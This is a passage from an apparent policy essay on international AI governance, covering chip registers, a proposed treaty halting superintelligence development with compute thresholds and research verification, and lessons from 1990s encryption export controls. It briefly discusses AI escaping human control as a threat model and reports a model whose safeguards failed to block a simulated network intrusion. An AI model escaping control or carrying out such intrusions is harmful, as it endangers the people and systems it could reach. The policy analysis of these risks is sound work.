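He expects such a regime to encourage smuggling, anger states that lose access and possibly increase tension with China. In 2024 he cited assessments that smuggling was fairly insignificant. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, which makes the register look more necessary but also harder to enforce.

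Unlike controls justified by the balance of power, the proposal gives states a way to regain access. A state could adopt the standards, let the agency check its compliance, and then buy the chips. China's case would show whether the members meant to honor this offer. If Chinese developers met every standard and the United States still refused to sell, safety would no longer explain the refusal. Belfield, however, thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

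### Limits on AI research

The broadest proposal would stop the leading countries as well as their rivals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI much more capable than people, possibly for decades. They fear that such AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies this danger.

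The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations and would monitor training above 10^22. Its members would locate existing chips and monitor any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. People could keep using existing AI, and researchers could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The Chinese draft of October 2026 restricts exports of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a hundred times the coalition's proposed limit, but leaves developers free to build them.

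Limits on computing would soon fail without limits on research. Better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without being monitored. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or helps people evade the agreement. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

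*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to help enforce a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and automatic checks of developers' code. Some would apply directly to scientists doing legal work in neighbouring areas, who might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. A precedent is the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment someone creates it.

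There are fairly few people to watch, probably thousands or tens of thousands, but much of their work needs little equipment. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, half the number that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more chips, so inspectors might catch researchers at that stage. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might report it. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

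| | NPT+ | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Emery‑Xu and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
| Main restriction | Spread beyond a few states | Chip sales to states without approved safeguards | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| Can the leaders keep advancing? | Yes, under agreed norms | Yes, under safety rules | No |
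| What other states could get | Compensation, perhaps use through an API | Chips, if they meet the standards | Continued use of existing AI |

Historical precedent favours agreements that don't restrict the leading powers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager examined arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Major powers signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, for example, but some already had nuclear weapons. The treaty also had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their proposed agreement yet, but think political leaders would change their minds if they took the risk of extinction seriously.

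### Catastrophe and power

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) separates the belief that superintelligence will escape human control from what it calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else. A person can hold both beliefs, but the first is a reason for the leading country to slow down along with everyone else, while the second is a reason for it to speed up, either to dominate or to stop a rival from doing so. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their agreement would give up the American lead.

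They also worry that a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled economic and military power. But they would want a halt even without this concern, which applies to Americans as much as to foreigners.

The two concerns have different consequences for scientific publication. A government afraid of catastrophe would restrict research, at home and abroad, that made dangerous AI easier to build. It would want everyone, including its rivals, to read about better ways to keep AI under control, because a failure in China could kill people in the United States. A government trying to preserve its lead would worry about any discovery that helped a rival's economy, such as an AI method for designing cheaper batteries. It might even keep a safety technique secret if the technique made AI reliable enough for wider business use.

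Some papers would worry both a government guarding its lead over a rival and a government trying to limit the spread of dangerous models. A method that cut the cost of training by two-thirds, for example, would help the rival catch up and let more people afford to train dangerous models. If the rival discovered the method for itself a year later, the first government would have little left to protect and could let its scientists publish. The second would still want to keep the method from everyone who did not have it.

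The same applies to open-weight models. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would still be dangerous when it was old, so a government concerned with catastrophe would never want its weights released. A government concerned with power could allow the release once it had a better model, and might even encourage it as a way to win foreign users or take customers from a rival's paid models. China's draft rule follows the second approach, since it covers models according to whether they rank in the world's top ten.

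Existing export law gives both governments limited help. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that controls usually cover AI software when it is specially designed for a listed item or exported for certain military uses. They generally exempt basic research and anything in the public domain. A general-purpose model that anyone can download may therefore escape control, even if it is dangerous or enriches a rival.

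An order like the one issued in June 2026 is easier to apply because the model is still on the developer's computers. The June 2026 order applied only to foreigners, which makes sense if the fear is that foreign spies or criminals will misuse a model. The restriction makes less sense as protection against an AI system escaping control, since an American user could also cause that accident.

### Encryption and copyable software

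In the 1990s the United States tried to contain strong encryption, another kind of software that people could copy almost for free. It classified encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating securely. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the effort as a failure. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, companies lobbied against the rules, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

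For years, American companies could generally export only encryption programs with 40-bit keys. A determined attacker could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible keys. But anyone abroad could get a stronger program called PGP, which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991 and which soon spread over the internet. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters also published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the restrictions on source code violated freedom of speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

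Export controls on encryption affected ordinary customers more than the adversaries they were meant for. Many people abroad used the version of an American web browser with weak encryption because it was the one they were offered, while a foreign intelligence service could write its own encryption or download PGP. The chip controls in place since 2022 have a similar weakness against weapons laboratories.

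AI methods are about as hard to contain as encryption, because a researcher can explain one in a few pages. Trained models are easier to contain. A competent programmer could turn a published encryption method into a program that ran on a home computer, but a published AI method is of limited use to someone who cannot afford a large training run. A developer can also make money from a model without handing over a copy, by keeping it on its own servers and selling only the answers, although rivals may learn from those answers or steal the weights.

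Once a developer publishes the weights, much of this protection disappears. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody could recall all the copies. Running the model is harder, since it would take at least 35 H100s just to hold the parameters in memory. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a country runs, which matters for its economy. They are much less useful against a criminal group that needs only one copy and can rent the chips.

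Such a group could already use Kimi K3. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes reported that the model had broken all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, with their safeguards turned off for the test.

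Keeping the best models closed would delay the spread of their abilities, but the delay shrinks as training gets cheaper. If a model costs $100 million to train and the computing needed to train an equally capable one falls by two-thirds each year, another developer could match it after five years for about $400,000.
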